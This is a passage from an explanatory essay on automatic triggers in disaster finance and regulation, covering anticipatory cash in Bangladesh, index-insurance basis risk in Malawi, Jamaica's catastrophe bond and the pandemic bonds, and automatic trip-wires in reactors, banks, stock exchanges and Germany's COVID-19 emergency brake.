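The trigger itself seems to account for only part of the time saved in 2020. *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2021) reports that in the 2019 flood, the UN's emergency fund approved the money 35 days after the peak, but households received it only after about 100 days. A trigger that replaced only the decision to pay would have left the roughly 65 days between approval and delivery in place. The rest of the time saved in 2020 came from lists of recipients, phone checks and a mobile-money contract.

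The trigger fired correctly, but delivery was still the weak point. WFP aimed to reach 40,000 households, contacted 38,000 by phone and paid 23,434. It had time to contract only one mobile-wallet company, bKash, so households without a working bKash account got nothing.

### What early cash did in Bangladesh

The researchers couldn't randomise during an emergency, so they used that gap to compare households that got the cash with households on the same lists that missed out because of their accounts. *The Importance of Being Early* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the study, drew a sample of 6,803 paid and 2,235 unpaid households and surveyed them by phone 10 to 12 weeks after the transfer.

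| Outcome | Without the cash | Estimated with the cash |
|---|---|---|
| Moved livestock to safety | 17% | 21% |
| Bought food before the peak | 38% | 42% |
| Lost goats, sheep or pigs | 31% | 28% |
| Children ate three meals the day before the survey | 80% | 84% |
| Life satisfaction, from 0 to 10 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| An adult went a whole day without food during the flood | 29% | about 11% |

The last row comes from a smaller survey in December, in which people had to remember what had happened in July. The other effects are modest, which is unsurprising for a payment of about $53 in a flood that lasted more than a month. Some of these effects may also have come from the payment acting as a warning, since it arrived from WFP in the middle of July. Only 60% of the unpaid households said they had received any warning.

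In the published version, adults' diets were not significantly better, and households that borrowed did not borrow significantly less or at significantly lower interest. The 2021 working paper had reported improvements in both diets and borrowing. It had also found no significant increase in preparation overall, while the published version found that paid households took 9% more precautions. The results changed so much between versions that it would be unwise to rely on any single one.

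The design also has limits. The paid households were slightly better educated, and nobody had surveyed either group before the flood. Seeing neighbours get money may have made the unpaid households less satisfied, which would exaggerate the gain in satisfaction, the largest among the survey's main measures. The researchers checked for these problems as far as they could, and most of the results held up.

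The study mainly compares cash with no cash, so it can't show that early cash works better than the same cash paid later. The 2021 paper acknowledged this, but it also reported a small gain for each day the money came earlier, and a rough calculation that found a benefit only if the money came within 12 days of the local peak. The abstract of *The Importance of Being Early* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2024) still included the claim that acting a day earlier brings a benefit, but the abstract of the published version leaves it out.

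WFP sent more than half of the payments on 14 July and the last on 30 July. On most outcomes the researchers couldn't distinguish the later groups from the first, which is another reason to doubt that single days matter so much. This evidence is limited because the water peaked at different times in different villages, so 30 July wasn't late everywhere. The later randomised trial by Christian and colleagues gives better evidence on timing. In that trial, the early group ate somewhat better until the other group got its money. Together the two studies support paying early because it spares people several bad weeks, but neither shows that it leaves families permanently better off.

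### A rainfall rule in Mexico

Mexico's federal disaster fund, Fonden, helped pay for repairs to public infrastructure and poor people's housing. After heavy rain, a municipality was eligible for reconstruction money if its rainfall had passed a cut-off fixed in the fund's rules. Officials then assessed the damage to decide how much to release. The fund thus combined an index trigger with something like an indemnity payment.

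In *Rules for Recovery*, Del Valle, de Janvry and Sadoulet (2020) used the cut-off to measure the fund's effect, a method economists call regression discontinuity. A municipality just above the cut-off had almost the same rain as one just below, so the two should have suffered about equally, but only the first was likely to get help. Any jump in recovery at the cut-off is therefore probably due to the fund. The researchers measured economic activity by the brightness of each municipality's lights at night, seen from satellites, and found that activity recovered better in the places that qualified.

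This is good evidence that rule-based money helped, but weaker evidence for the rule itself, because the municipalities below the cut-off mostly went without Fonden's help. Comparing a rule with discretion would require a second fund of the same size whose officials chose the recipients case by case. The method also measures the effect only near the cut-off, so the benefit in the worst-hit places, which were far above it, could have been larger or smaller.

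In 2020 the Mexican Congress voted to abolish the fund along with more than a hundred other public trusts, which the government of President López Obrador had criticised as opaque and open to corruption. Disaster relief has since depended on the annual budget. A legislature can take back money it has set aside, even if the rule for spending it is good. Jamaica's bond was safer in this respect because the money belonged to investors, who had no vote on whether to pay.

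### Warnings without a rule

In the second half of 2010, forecasters began warning that the rains in Somalia would probably fail and that severe hunger could follow. Large sums arrived only after the UN declared a famine in July 2011, when many people had already died. Donors had a rough index in the regular food-security reports, but no threshold that required them to pay, so they could respond to each new warning with more discussion. A famine declaration brought in money because it made the disaster visible to the public, but by definition it comes when people are already dying of hunger.

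Clarke and Dercon (2016), in *Dull Disasters?*, argue that governments and agencies usually wait for a catastrophe and then appeal for money, so the amount and timing of aid depend on publicity and on what donors can spare. They propose that the parties agree beforehand on a plan for who does what, a quick way of deciding based on data, and finance that is ready before the event. If that works, responding to a disaster becomes a dull administrative task. Dercon later co-wrote the Bangladesh study, which cites the book for the point that relief money tends to reach households late.

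Their argument explains the delay in funding for Somalia better than it explains the whole famine. Much of the south was under the control of al-Shabaab, an armed group that had banned several aid agencies, and American counter-terrorism law made donors afraid that aid would end up in its hands. A rainfall trigger would have released funds months earlier, but someone would still have had to get food past the roadblocks. Hunger also depends on food prices and fighting, which makes it harder to index than the height of a river. Part of the money could still have been released on a forecast for uses that didn't require access to the worst areas, such as stocking food across the border in Kenya. If the rains had come, the agencies could have used that food elsewhere.

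## How often does an index miss the harm it stands for?

A rainfall trigger for Somalia would sometimes have paid out when most people could eat, and sometimes not paid out when they couldn't. The chance of no payment given a loss and the chance of a payment given no loss together measure an index's basis risk, or how often it errs in this way.

Take an invented record of 100 growing seasons, 10 of them bad.

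| | Bad seasons | Good seasons | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Index fires** | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| **Index does not fire** | 3 | 85 | 88 |

The index misses 3 of the 10 losses, or 30%, and pays in 5 of the 90 seasons without a loss, or about 6%. Because seasons without a loss are so much more common, only 7 of the 12 payments, or 58%, go to people who had a loss. The index was right in 92 of the 100 seasons, which is only slightly better than an index that never paid, since that would have been right in 90.

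Even a century of records leaves the miss rate very uncertain. If those records contain ten bad seasons and the index missed three of them, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from about 7% to 65%. Real designers have shorter records. According to RMS, a firm that models catastrophe risk, the Caribbean pool CCRIF based its rainfall model on 14 years of data, and African Risk Capacity (ARC), an African Union agency that insures governments against drought, based its own model on 35 years.

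When payouts follow a sliding scale, the size of the error also matters. RMS measures it as a share of the layer of losses the buyer wants to cover. Suppose a government wants cover for $200 million of losses above the first $200 million. If a disaster costs $300 million, the ideal payment is $100 million. A payment of $60 million would be $40 million too low, or 20% of the layer, and a payment of $150 million would be $50 million too high, or 25%.

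### Where the errors come from

Sometimes the designers have picked the wrong variable. The Solomon Islands belonged to a Pacific pilot scheme that paid on modelled losses. In March 2014 a flood there killed 22 people, left 10,000 homeless and cost more than $100 million, but the policy only covered floods that came with a cyclone or earthquake, so the government got nothing and left the scheme. Kenya's livestock insurance programme uses satellite images of grazing conditions to track the harm more closely. According to Clyde & Co's *Parametric Insurance Paper*, the programme sends herders money by mobile phone for feed, water and veterinary medicine while their animals are still alive. Pasture is a better guide to hunger in cattle than rainfall is, but the satellite images don't detect cattle disease.

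The measurement itself can also be poor, as when the river forecasts at Bahadurabad were too low. The usual problem with a weather station is its distance from the farm, because rain can fall on the station but not on the farm.

Even when the measurements are accurate, the model that uses them to estimate damage may be wrong. A rainfall model relies on assumptions about which crop farmers planted and when, and a hurricane model relies on assumptions about where the buildings are and how strong they are.

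The last source of error is variation within the area that the index covers. Before Malawi joined ARC, it had a four-year contract based on a national average drought index. The contract never paid out, although there were droughts, because enough rain always fell elsewhere in the country to keep the average from crossing the threshold. Using smaller areas would reduce this error but require more stations, and some variation would remain even between neighbouring farms.

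### How cover can leave the buyer worse off

Index insurance can make the worst outcome worse, unlike ordinary insurance, which improves it. The economist Daniel Clarke showed this in a model of a household deciding how much cover to buy.

Suppose a household earns 100 and loses 50 of it in a bad season. It buys a policy that pays 50 whenever the index fires, which happens in 12% of seasons, as in the record above. The insurer charges 1.2 times the expected payout of 6, so the premium is 7.2.

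| Season | Chance | Income without cover | Income with cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, index pays | 7% | 50 | 92.8 |
| Loss, index doesn't pay | 3% | 50 | 42.8 |
| No loss, index doesn't pay | 85% | 100 | 92.8 |
| No loss, index pays | 5% | 100 | 142.8 |

The household's worst outcome is 42.8 with cover and 50 without, because in three seasons out of a hundred it loses its crop and the policy it bought for 7.2 pays nothing.

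From this, Clarke (2011) showed in *A Theory of Rational Demand for Index Insurance* that the most cautious buyers, who care only about the worst that can happen, should buy no index cover at any price above zero. People who don't mind risk at all should also refuse it if the premium exceeds the expected payout, because they would lose money on average. Demand therefore comes from people in between. Economists often measure caution with a coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is higher for more cautious people. In the example, a household with a coefficient of 4 is better off buying the policy than having no cover, but households with coefficients of 1 and 10 are better off without it.

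Clarke also found a price above which no risk-averse person should buy any cover. Cover helps only if it moves money into the bad seasons, so the average payout in those seasons has to exceed the premium. If q is the chance that the index fires and m is the premium divided by the expected payout, this means the chance of payment given a loss has to be greater than qm. In the example, the average payout in a bad season is 70% of 50, or 35, well above the premium of 7.2. The policy would become worthless to every risk-averse buyer at a premium of 35, when m is about 5.8.

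Real policies can be much closer to this limit. Clarke tested rainfall policies for maize, sold in 2009 in an unnamed developing country, against nine years of average yields in 31 subdistricts. The policies would have paid nothing for 5 of the 13 worst harvests on record. The average payout was 52% of the maximum in those 13 cases and 29.7% across all years. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a limit of 1.75 for m. Rainfall policies sold without subsidy in India were at or above that limit. Researchers who priced seven of them found values of m from 1.75 to 5.26, and another team found an average of 3.4.

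In trials in two Indian states, only 5% to 10% of households in the study areas bought rainfall cover, although they overwhelmingly named rainfall as their biggest risk. Clarke's result suggests that many of these farmers were right not to buy it, whereas economists had blamed distrust, lack of cash or poor understanding. His calculation takes the link between payouts and harvests from one country and the prices from another, so it doesn't prove that the Indian policies were bad. It also uses average yields for a whole subdistrict. The basis risk for one farmer was probably higher, since a single farm can fail when its neighbours do well. The journal version of the paper, Clarke (2016), adds a simple ratio for monitoring basis risk.

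When an index fails to trigger a payment for a real loss, a government is in a better position than a farmer because it can borrow. But it has to explain to voters why no payment came.

### Malawi, 2016

In 2015 Malawi paid ARC a $4.7 million premium for drought cover. Reeves (2017) sets out the terms in *The wrong model for resilience*, a report for the charity ActionAid. ARC would pay if its computer model, Africa RiskView, estimated that a drought had affected more than 1.39 million people and that helping them would cost more than $58.58 million. The payout would be a share of the cost above that figure, up to $30 million. The model used satellite rainfall data to estimate whether a reference crop had received enough water, then applied fixed information about how vulnerable the population was.

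A severe drought followed, and the government declared a national emergency in April 2016. In May, the government, UN agencies and charities estimated that 6.5 million people needed food aid. ARC's model estimated that drought had affected 20,594 people, about 1.5% of the number required for a payout.

ARC found that the model was based on a maize variety with a long growing cycle, but farmers had switched to one with a shorter cycle. Rerunning the model with the shorter-cycle variety led to a payout of $8.1 million, which Malawi's finance minister announced on 16 November 2016, according to EnviroNews Nigeria (2016). Malawi received the money in January 2017, nine months after declaring the emergency. It covered about 2% of the estimated $395 million cost of the whole drought response.

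The two head counts measured slightly different things. Malawi entered the season with its grain reserve almost empty after a bad harvest in 2015, and its neighbours were short of food too, so the lack of rain in 2016 doesn't account for all 6.5 million people. ActionAid was also campaigning for donors to pause their promotion of such insurance. Still, ARC's own correction raised Malawi's payment from nothing to well above the premium, so the original calculation was almost certainly wrong.

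ARC changed the crop assumption after the event. RMS warned that this gave other countries a precedent to cite the next time a policy failed to pay. The trigger had in effect become a slow, discretionary decision. Malawi didn't renew its policy for the following season. ActionAid also objected to the baseline. According to Public Finance Focus' *Climate risk insurance scheme ‘failed Malawi’*, the water index had to fall below its median for the past five years, so one severe drought made the next payout harder to get. Malawi later bought cover again, and Associated Press' *Malawi receives an insurance payout of $11.2 million for El Nino-linked drought* (2024) reported that it received $11.2 million for the 2024 drought.

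### Jamaica, 2024

Hurricane Beryl passed just south of Jamaica in July 2024, more than a year before Hurricane Melissa triggered the country's catastrophe bond in full. Artemis reported in an early analysis that Beryl had crossed two of the bond's 19 boxes, but that its central pressure near the coast was 959 millibars, too high for the boxes' thresholds of 950 and 940. A neighbouring box had a threshold of 960. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that an investment firm holding the bond counted six boxes crossed, but agreed that the pressure had been too high for a payout in any of them.

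Meenan estimates in *Hurricane Beryl*, an analysis for the Centre for Disaster Protection, that the bond would have paid at least $45 million if the storm had passed 15 kilometres further north or its pressure had been 10 millibars lower. A Moody's researcher quoted in Fortune's *Hurricane Beryl didn’t trigger a catastrophe bond, delivering a big win* (2024) put the margin at one or two millibars. Artemis' preliminary figures fit Meenan's estimate better.

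CVF-V20's *Insights Financial Protection* (2024), from a group of countries highly exposed to climate change, called for more flexible triggers. Caribbean heads of government asked for a review of catastrophe bonds. Bretton Woods Project's *Jamaica’s World Bank-brokered catastrophe bond fails to pay despite devastation* (2024) added that hurricanes had also damaged Jamaica in 2021 and 2022 without triggering the bond then in force. Jamaica was paying about 60% more per dollar of cover for the newer bond than for that earlier one, and donors no longer paid the premium.

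The World Bank changed little in the design of the 2026 bond and kept the 19 boxes. The new bond is more likely to pay out, but the Bank presents its terms as a renewal after Melissa, so they aren't evidence that either party thought the trigger had been wrong in 2024.

### The pandemic bonds, 2018 to 2020

After the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, the World Bank set up a fund to pay quickly for the response to large outbreaks. A steering body could release money from the fund's "cash window" whenever it agreed to. The "insurance window" drew partly on a catastrophe bond and paid only if several conditions were all met. RMS lists these as a minimum number of confirmed deaths, a sufficient growth rate and enough spread between countries. For Ebola, the spread condition required at least 20 confirmed deaths in a second country.

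By June 2019, an outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in August 2018 had caused more than 1,300 confirmed deaths there. RMS calculated that this was enough deaths for a first payout, and that the outbreak might also have met the growth condition. But the bond also required 20 deaths in a second country, and Uganda had only just confirmed its first. The outbreak ended a year later without meeting that requirement, so the bond never paid for it. The cash window had released $32 million by June 2019.

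The same bond covered coronaviruses. COVID-19 soon spread to many countries, but the payout conditions took time to meet, and the bond did not pay until April 2020, the month after the World Health Organization called the outbreak a pandemic. While poor countries waited, some investors tried to sell their holdings to avoid the loss. The World Bank scrapped the scheme that year instead of repairing the trigger.

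The conditions existed because investors wanted an objective test and the steering body could deal with outbreaks in a single country. But deaths come weeks after infections, and waiting for 20 of them across a border means waiting until containment has failed. Money is most useful early in an outbreak, when it can stop the spread, so an index based on spread releases it after it would have been most useful.

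### Is a miss outside the agreed layer a failure?

Insurers reply that people often blame a trigger for not doing something the policy never promised. Artemis' *Parametrics* says that buyers often don't see such a miss as a failure, because they bought the policy as one part of a larger plan. After Hurricane Beryl, a World Bank official told Fortune, "The parameter isn't the fine print, it is the print." Complaints can also be misleading. The Bahamian government left CCRIF in October 2016, saying it had received nothing for Hurricane Matthew. After an election, it emerged that the government hadn't paid its $900,000 premium. If it had, CCRIF would have paid it nearly $32 million.

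The reply holds up well for Beryl. Meenan's best argument is based on comparing the storm with the layer of losses the bond covered. The designers expected the bond to pay for losses that occur about once in 42 years. Beryl cost Jamaica about $200 million, or 1.1% of GDP, which made it the fifth most costly storm in 25 years relative to the economy. Twenty-five years is too short to establish precisely how large a one-in-42-year loss is, but a storm that four others exceeded in that time is unlikely to have caused one.

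He also points out that the finance ministry said afterwards that it didn't expect every storm to trigger every instrument. A government that has just missed a payout has reasons to say so, so what it said before the storm is better evidence. When the World Bank (2024) announced the bond in April, Jamaica said it wanted money for "a direct hit by a high intensity hurricane", and Beryl was intense but didn't hit the island directly.

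Meenan also argues that Jamaica had enough money from other sources. CCRIF paid $26.9 million, the government budgeted $85 million for relief and recovery, and the country could have borrowed another $207 million under a credit line with the Inter-American Development Bank. That shows the overall plan worked, but a loan, unlike an insurance payout, has to be repaid.

The reply fails for Malawi. Its policy covered droughts expected more often than Jamaica's one-in-42-year storms, and under the corrected model the 2016 drought fell within the range that both parties had meant to insure, so the index missed a loss it should have caught.

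Ebola is harder to classify. The insurance window excluded outbreaks confined to one country, so under the written terms the index did not miss. But an outbreak that kills over a thousand people is surely the kind of harm the fund was for, and whether it crosses a border is a poor guide to how much a country needs help. Even if the index measured its layer correctly, the insurers' reply doesn't settle whether anyone should have chosen that layer. In the COVID-19 case, the fund covered the right layer but paid late.

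The reply has a more general weakness when people define basis risk, as RMS does, as the difference between expectation and outcome. If the buyer's expectation is whatever the contract says, a correctly calculated payout can never be wrong. To make the claim testable, the parties would have to write down beforehand what size of loss the policy should pay for, then compare that with the assessed loss. Jamaica's bond passes this test because its designers had published how rare an event it was meant to cover.

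### What can reduce the misses?

The simplest remedy is to lower the threshold, but the extra payouts raise the premium. RMS suggests a cheaper version that pays a small amount at a low threshold and reserves the rest for severe events. With this design, Jamaica might have received a few million dollars for Hurricane Beryl.

Adding a second index can help more, depending on how the designers combine the two. Suppose the second index has the same record as the first in the invented example, and their errors are independent.

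| Rule | Bad seasons paid, out of 10 | Good seasons paid, out of 90 | Payments that meet a real loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One index | 7 | 5 | 58% |
| Pay if either index fires | 9.1 | 9.7 | 48% |
| Pay only if both fire | 4.9 | 0.3 | 95% |

Paying when either index triggers cuts the miss rate from 30% to 9%, but raises the expected payout, and therefore the premium, by more than half. Requiring both to trigger nearly eliminates false alarms but misses half the bad seasons. The pandemic bond required all its conditions to be met, which favored investors over patients. In practice the gains would be smaller, because two indices built from similar satellite data tend to be wrong in the same seasons.

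Unlike these two remedies, a second trigger based on surveyed losses requires somebody to judge the particular case, at least when measuring the losses. If Malawi's policy had also paid when an assessment found several million people in need of food, the count in May 2016 could have released money months earlier. But the assessors would have included officials of the government due to receive the payout, and ARC would have wanted a say in how they counted. India's more controlled version measures yields on a statistical sample of farms and pays everyone in the area according to the average. It detects losses from pests and diseases, which a rain gauge can't, though somebody has to wait for the harvest and inspect the fields.

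Clarke proposes gap insurance, which pays people who suffered a loss when the index didn't trigger a payout. Even refunding the premium would remove the outcome that deters the most cautious buyers. In the household example, a policy with such a refund would cost about 7.5 instead of 7.2, and the worst outcome would be 50, the same as without cover. But someone would have to verify the loss, and index insurance exists to avoid that cost. Clarke suggests leaving verification to extended families or village groups, who already know whose crop failed. The insurer would pay the group according to an index, and the group would decide who needed the money.

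A reserve fund gives the government some money to spend when the index misses a disaster, though it doesn't make the index more accurate. Several Malawian officials told ActionAid they would rather put some of the premium into such a fund. At $4.7 million a year, Malawi would have needed more than six years without a disaster to save the $30 million its policy could pay. Ministers would also have to decide when to spend the fund, unless they gave it its own trigger.

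Discretionary top-ups bring back the most judgement. The pandemic fund's cash window was one, and it got money to the Congo when the trigger didn't. ARC's recalculation for Malawi had a similar effect, but it reopened a contract after the loss, whereas the cash window had its own money and left the bond's terms alone. An investor in Jamaica's bond told Fortune that it liked parametric triggers because they leave little uncertainty after an event. If investors expected governments to renegotiate every near miss, they would charge for it in advance, and countries that never asked for an exception would pay higher premiums too.

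## What happened when reactors, banks, stock exchanges and governments used automatic triggers?

For decades, engineers and lawmakers have used triggers that stop or restrict an activity instead of releasing money. Some have worked almost unnoticed, but China withdrew one after four trading days.

### Nuclear reactors

A reactor's protection system constantly compares measurements such as power, pressure and temperature with preset limits. It typically has three or four separate sensors for each quantity and acts when at least two of them show that a limit has been crossed. If each of three sensors fails 1% of the time, independently of the others, at least two fail together only about 0.03% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to false readings, so voting reduces both missed events and false alarms. Voting helps less when each measurement is less reliable. If three independent indices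 each missed 30% of losses, as the one in the invented rainfall policy does, the same voting rule would still miss about 22%.

A nuclear reactor's automatic shutdown system is a hard trigger. When it fires, control rods drop into the core and stop the chain reaction within seconds. After a false alarm, the owner loses some electricity sales and restarts the plant. The core still gives off heat after a shutdown, so other triggers start emergency cooling. Regulators in several countries don't let designers rely on operators to act during roughly the first half hour of an accident, because people need time to work out what has gone wrong.

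The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, shows why. The reactor shut itself down within seconds of a fault in its cooling system, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water poured out. A light in the control room showed only that the power holding the valve open had gone off, so the operators assumed the valve had shut. According to the Online Ethics Center, more than 100 alarms sounded in the first few minutes. Two minutes into the accident, falling pressure automatically started the emergency pumps, which sent about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the reactor.

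The operators then cut back that flow. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, says no instrument showed how much water covered the core, so the operators relied on the water level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling system. That level was high even while the core was losing water, and they were trying to keep the tank from filling completely. If they had left the pumps on, the accident would have been little more than a nuisance. Instead the core partly melted, although the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* reports no detectable health effects from the small radioactive releases.

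Both the operators and the automatic system were following an index. The operators' index had severe basis risk in this kind of accident, while the automatic system watched pressure, which happened to be the better guide. But the automatic system couldn't diagnose the stuck valve. A supervisor who had just arrived did that, and the staff closed a backup valve after more than two hours.

Eight days after the accident, the NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979) told plant owners to make sure their procedures and training did not lead operators to override automatic safety actions. Operators could still add to those actions, but it was dangerous to let them remove protection while they were confused about the state of the plant.

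### Banks

American bank supervisors in the 1980s had wide discretion and often delayed action. They let many failing savings institutions stay open, hoping they would recover, while owners with little left to lose took larger risks. GAO's *Bank and Thrift Regulation* (1996), a report from Congress's audit office, put the resulting losses to the deposit insurance funds at more than $125 billion. GAO's earlier review, *Bank Supervision*, concluded that regulators could and should have taken stronger action in 37 of 72 cases, and proposed a "tripwire system" to make them act.

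Congress passed a version of this in 1991, called prompt corrective action. The index is capital, roughly the value of a bank's assets minus what it owes. The law sorts banks into five categories, with tighter restrictions as capital falls. A bank with too little capital has to produce a plan for restoring it. If its tangible equity falls to 2% of its assets or less, regulators generally have to close it within 90 days. This closure rule is a presumptive trigger, because regulators can choose another course only if the bank's main regulator and the deposit insurer, the FDIC, both agree and document why it would serve the insurance fund better.

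The law had its first serious test after 2007. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) followed the 569 banks that fell below the capital thresholds between January 2006 and September 2010.

| Position at the end of the period | Banks |
|---|---|
| Failed | 270 |
| Still short of capital or on the list of problem banks | 223 |
| Dissolved with little or no loss to the insurance fund | 46 |
| Open and out of trouble | 30 |

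Another 25 banks failed without ever crossing a threshold, so the trigger fired for 270 of 295 failures, or 92%. It fired too late, although it would count as an excellent index by the measure used for rainfall policies. Nearly half of the failures came after two quarters or less below the threshold. All 270 banks caused losses to the insurance fund, with a median loss of 27.7% of their assets, compared with 29.1% for the 25 that never crossed a threshold. After allowing for differences in the banks' finances, the auditors found that losses were one to three percentage points lower when the trigger had fired, a gap small enough to be chance.

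Capital falls late because a bank can have many borrowers in arrears before it records the losses. GAO found that bad loans, weak earnings and a shortage of assets that a bank could sell quickly gave warning one to two years ahead. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of bad loans raised a bank's estimated chance of failing within a year from 2.8% to 7.8%. The auditors took most of these indicators from research published in the 1990s, so they weren't relying only on hindsight about 2008. In a joint review (Federal Reserve OIG, 2011), the banking agencies' inspectors general also blamed the limits of a capital-based trigger and the speed of the downturn.

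None of this makes a good case for returning to discretion. More than 80% of the failed banks had been on a regulator's watch list, for over a year on average, before they failed. The regulators had the information and the legal power to act, yet in many cases they took no enforcement action, or took it only in the last days before the trigger fired or the bank failed. They resembled the official in the earlier break-even example, who sees danger well but acts on it too rarely. GAO recommended that regulators consider adding triggers based on earlier signs, and the regulators generally agreed.

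The figures on failed banks also leave out any bank that the law kept from failing. FDIC officials told GAO that banks often hold extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds. If so, the trigger influenced banks even when it wasn't activated, as Kydland and Prescott's argument about anticipated policy would predict. The officials were describing their own system, though, and GAO didn't measure how many failures it prevented.

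Silicon Valley Bank was a more extreme case of the same weakness. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose in 2022. By the end of that year the unrealised loss on the bonds it planned to hold to maturity was about $15 billion, nearly as much as all its capital. Accounting rules let it keep those bonds on its books at cost, so its capital ratios still put it in the top category. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

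Even an accurate capital figure would have been hard to use that week, because banks report capital quarterly and this one collapsed in two days. But an index that counted the bond losses could have set off the trigger months earlier. Supervisors had also warned the bank about its management of these risks without forcing it to fix them. Three of the agencies had already told GAO in 2011 that banks with sudden liquidity problems often failed without setting off the capital trigger.

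### Stock exchanges

American exchanges adopted market-wide trading halts, known as circuit breakers, after share prices fell by more than a fifth on 19 October 1987. The halts are meant to give traders time to take in information and find buyers before panic takes over. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by the exchanges and several large trading firms, records how often the thresholds have changed.

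US stock exchanges first set their triggers for halting trading at falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow Jones index, or 12% and 19% at the time. As share prices rose over the following decade, a fixed number of points became a smaller percentage. Even after the exchanges had raised the lower threshold to 350 points, a fall of only 4.5% stopped trading on 27 October 1997. A second halt closed the market for the day when it was down about 7%, which the industry thought was far too soon. The exchanges then changed the thresholds to 10%, 20% and 30%. In May 2010 the market dropped about 9% and rebounded within minutes without triggering a halt.

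Since 2012 the index has been the S&P 500, which tracks 500 large companies. Its publisher, S&P Dow Jones Indices, calculates a new value every second. A fall of 7% from the previous day's close halts trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% halts it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Falls of 7% halted trading four times in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread.

| Date | Time of the halt | Lowest point that day | Close |
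|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 am | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 am | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 am, one second after opening | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56 pm | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The mechanism stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities on time, and the Working Group found that volatility settled after each reopening. The one manual link was to CME, the Chicago futures exchange, whose staff heard about each halt on a conference call and stopped their own market about a minute later. About 4,400 contracts traded in those gaps.

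It is less clear whether the market needed the halts, because nobody can observe how those mornings would have gone without them. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that shares became more volatile immediately after trading reopened, but that the halts encouraged people to buy the shares that had fallen hardest. Hui Chen, a finance professor quoted by MIT Sloan, saw no obvious signs of dysfunction as prices approached the threshold and thought the market would probably have been fine without a pause. If he is right, the four halts were false alarms that stopped trading for a total of an hour.

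China's version did much more damage. From 1 January 2016, a 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large companies, halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. The market closed early on 4 January and again on 7 January, after only 14 minutes of actual trading (Macauley 2016, *What just happened to China's stock markets*). The regulator suspended the rule that evening. Fortune's *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016) quotes the regulator's spokesman as saying that the rule wasn't the main reason for the slump but had done more harm than good.

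### Do traders rush to sell as a halt approaches?

Investors blamed the Chinese failure on what economists call the magnet effect. Suppose the market is down 6% and trading will stop for the day if the fall reaches 7%. Anyone who may need cash before tomorrow has a reason to sell now. Their selling pushes the market closer to the 7% limit, which gives others a stronger reason to sell, so the trigger helps cause the fall it was meant to limit.

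Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a model in which this happens. Investors dislike holding shares that they can't sell during a halt, so the price has to fall further to attract buyers as the halt gets closer. The researchers also found that in US futures trading from 2013 to 2020, as the market approached a threshold, volatility rose at an increasing rate, trading picked up and sharp falls became more likely, as the model predicts. But markets tend to behave like this in any steep fall, so it is hard to be sure how much of it the threshold caused.

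Research on Chinese shares supports this. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, found that the two halts delayed price adjustment and increased volatility. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined shares approaching their own daily price ceilings during the collapse. On one measure, the pull of the ceiling was six times as strong when the market came within 3% of a halt, but only a small group of shares hit their ceilings.

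By contrast, the World Federation of Exchanges, an industry body, studied the March 2020 halts and found that traders tended to avoid aggressive trading just before them. The Working Group also rejected a magnet effect at 7% and 13%. It noted that the market fell 6.07% on 11 March without reaching 7%, and that on the four days with halts it later settled at levels unrelated to either threshold. But we can't infer from a further fall in prices after a halt whether traders had rushed to sell before it. Both bodies also represent exchanges, which have an interest in showing that their rules work.

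March 2020 is a weak test. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, after bad news overnight, so traders had little time to watch prices approach the threshold. Only the fall on 18 March built up over a couple of hours. Older research on price limits for single shares and futures is also inconclusive. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) describes results that conflict from market to market.

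The effect most likely depends on the design. A 15-minute pause gives an investor little reason to panic. In China the thresholds were only two percentage points apart, and the upper one, a 7% fall, locked investors in until the next day. A fall of that size was not extraordinary for such a volatile market. The Working Group drew no conclusion about the American 20% threshold, which also closes the market for the day and has never been triggered.

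### Germany's emergency brake

In March 2021 Germany's federal and state leaders agreed to tighten COVID-19 restrictions wherever weekly infections passed 100 per 100,000 people. Several states crossed that level but kept their shops open or found other exceptions. Parliament responded in April with a law that applied without a decision by the state. Once a district had exceeded 100 on three consecutive days, restrictions on private meetings and a curfew from 10 pm took effect two days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *‘Situation of Extreme Danger’*. Schools had to close above 165, as DW reported. The law expired at the end of June.

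Weekly reported cases peaked in late April at about 170 per 100,000 and had fallen below 10 by the time the law expired. Infections had probably stopped rising before the law could have had much effect, because people usually appear in the case count a week or more after they catch the virus. Statisticians at the University of Munich made this point in May 2021. Vaccination and warmer weather also helped to bring cases down. An expert committee that reviewed Germany's pandemic measures in 2022 found the data too poor to isolate the effect of most individual restrictions.

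Comparing districts just above and just below 100, as economists did with Mexico's rainfall cut-off, would not cleanly isolate the brake's effect, because people travel between districts and the states had their own restrictions below the threshold. The brake clearly made governments act more consistently, but it is still uncertain how many infections it prevented.

The federal emergency brake also changed how people could object. No official had issued an order that a resident could contest in a local administrative court, so opponents went straight to the constitutional court. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Federal pandemic emergency brake I (curfews and contact restrictions)* (2021) held that such measures must meet the usual constitutional standards in every respect. The court rejected the complaints, as its *Unsuccessful constitutional complaints regarding curfews and contact restrictions*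 (2021) announced that November. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil liberties group, objected that the judges had given parliament wide latitude and asked only whether its choices were justifiable. On that reading, the ruling established that a legislature may use a trigger like this but left open whether this one was well chosen.

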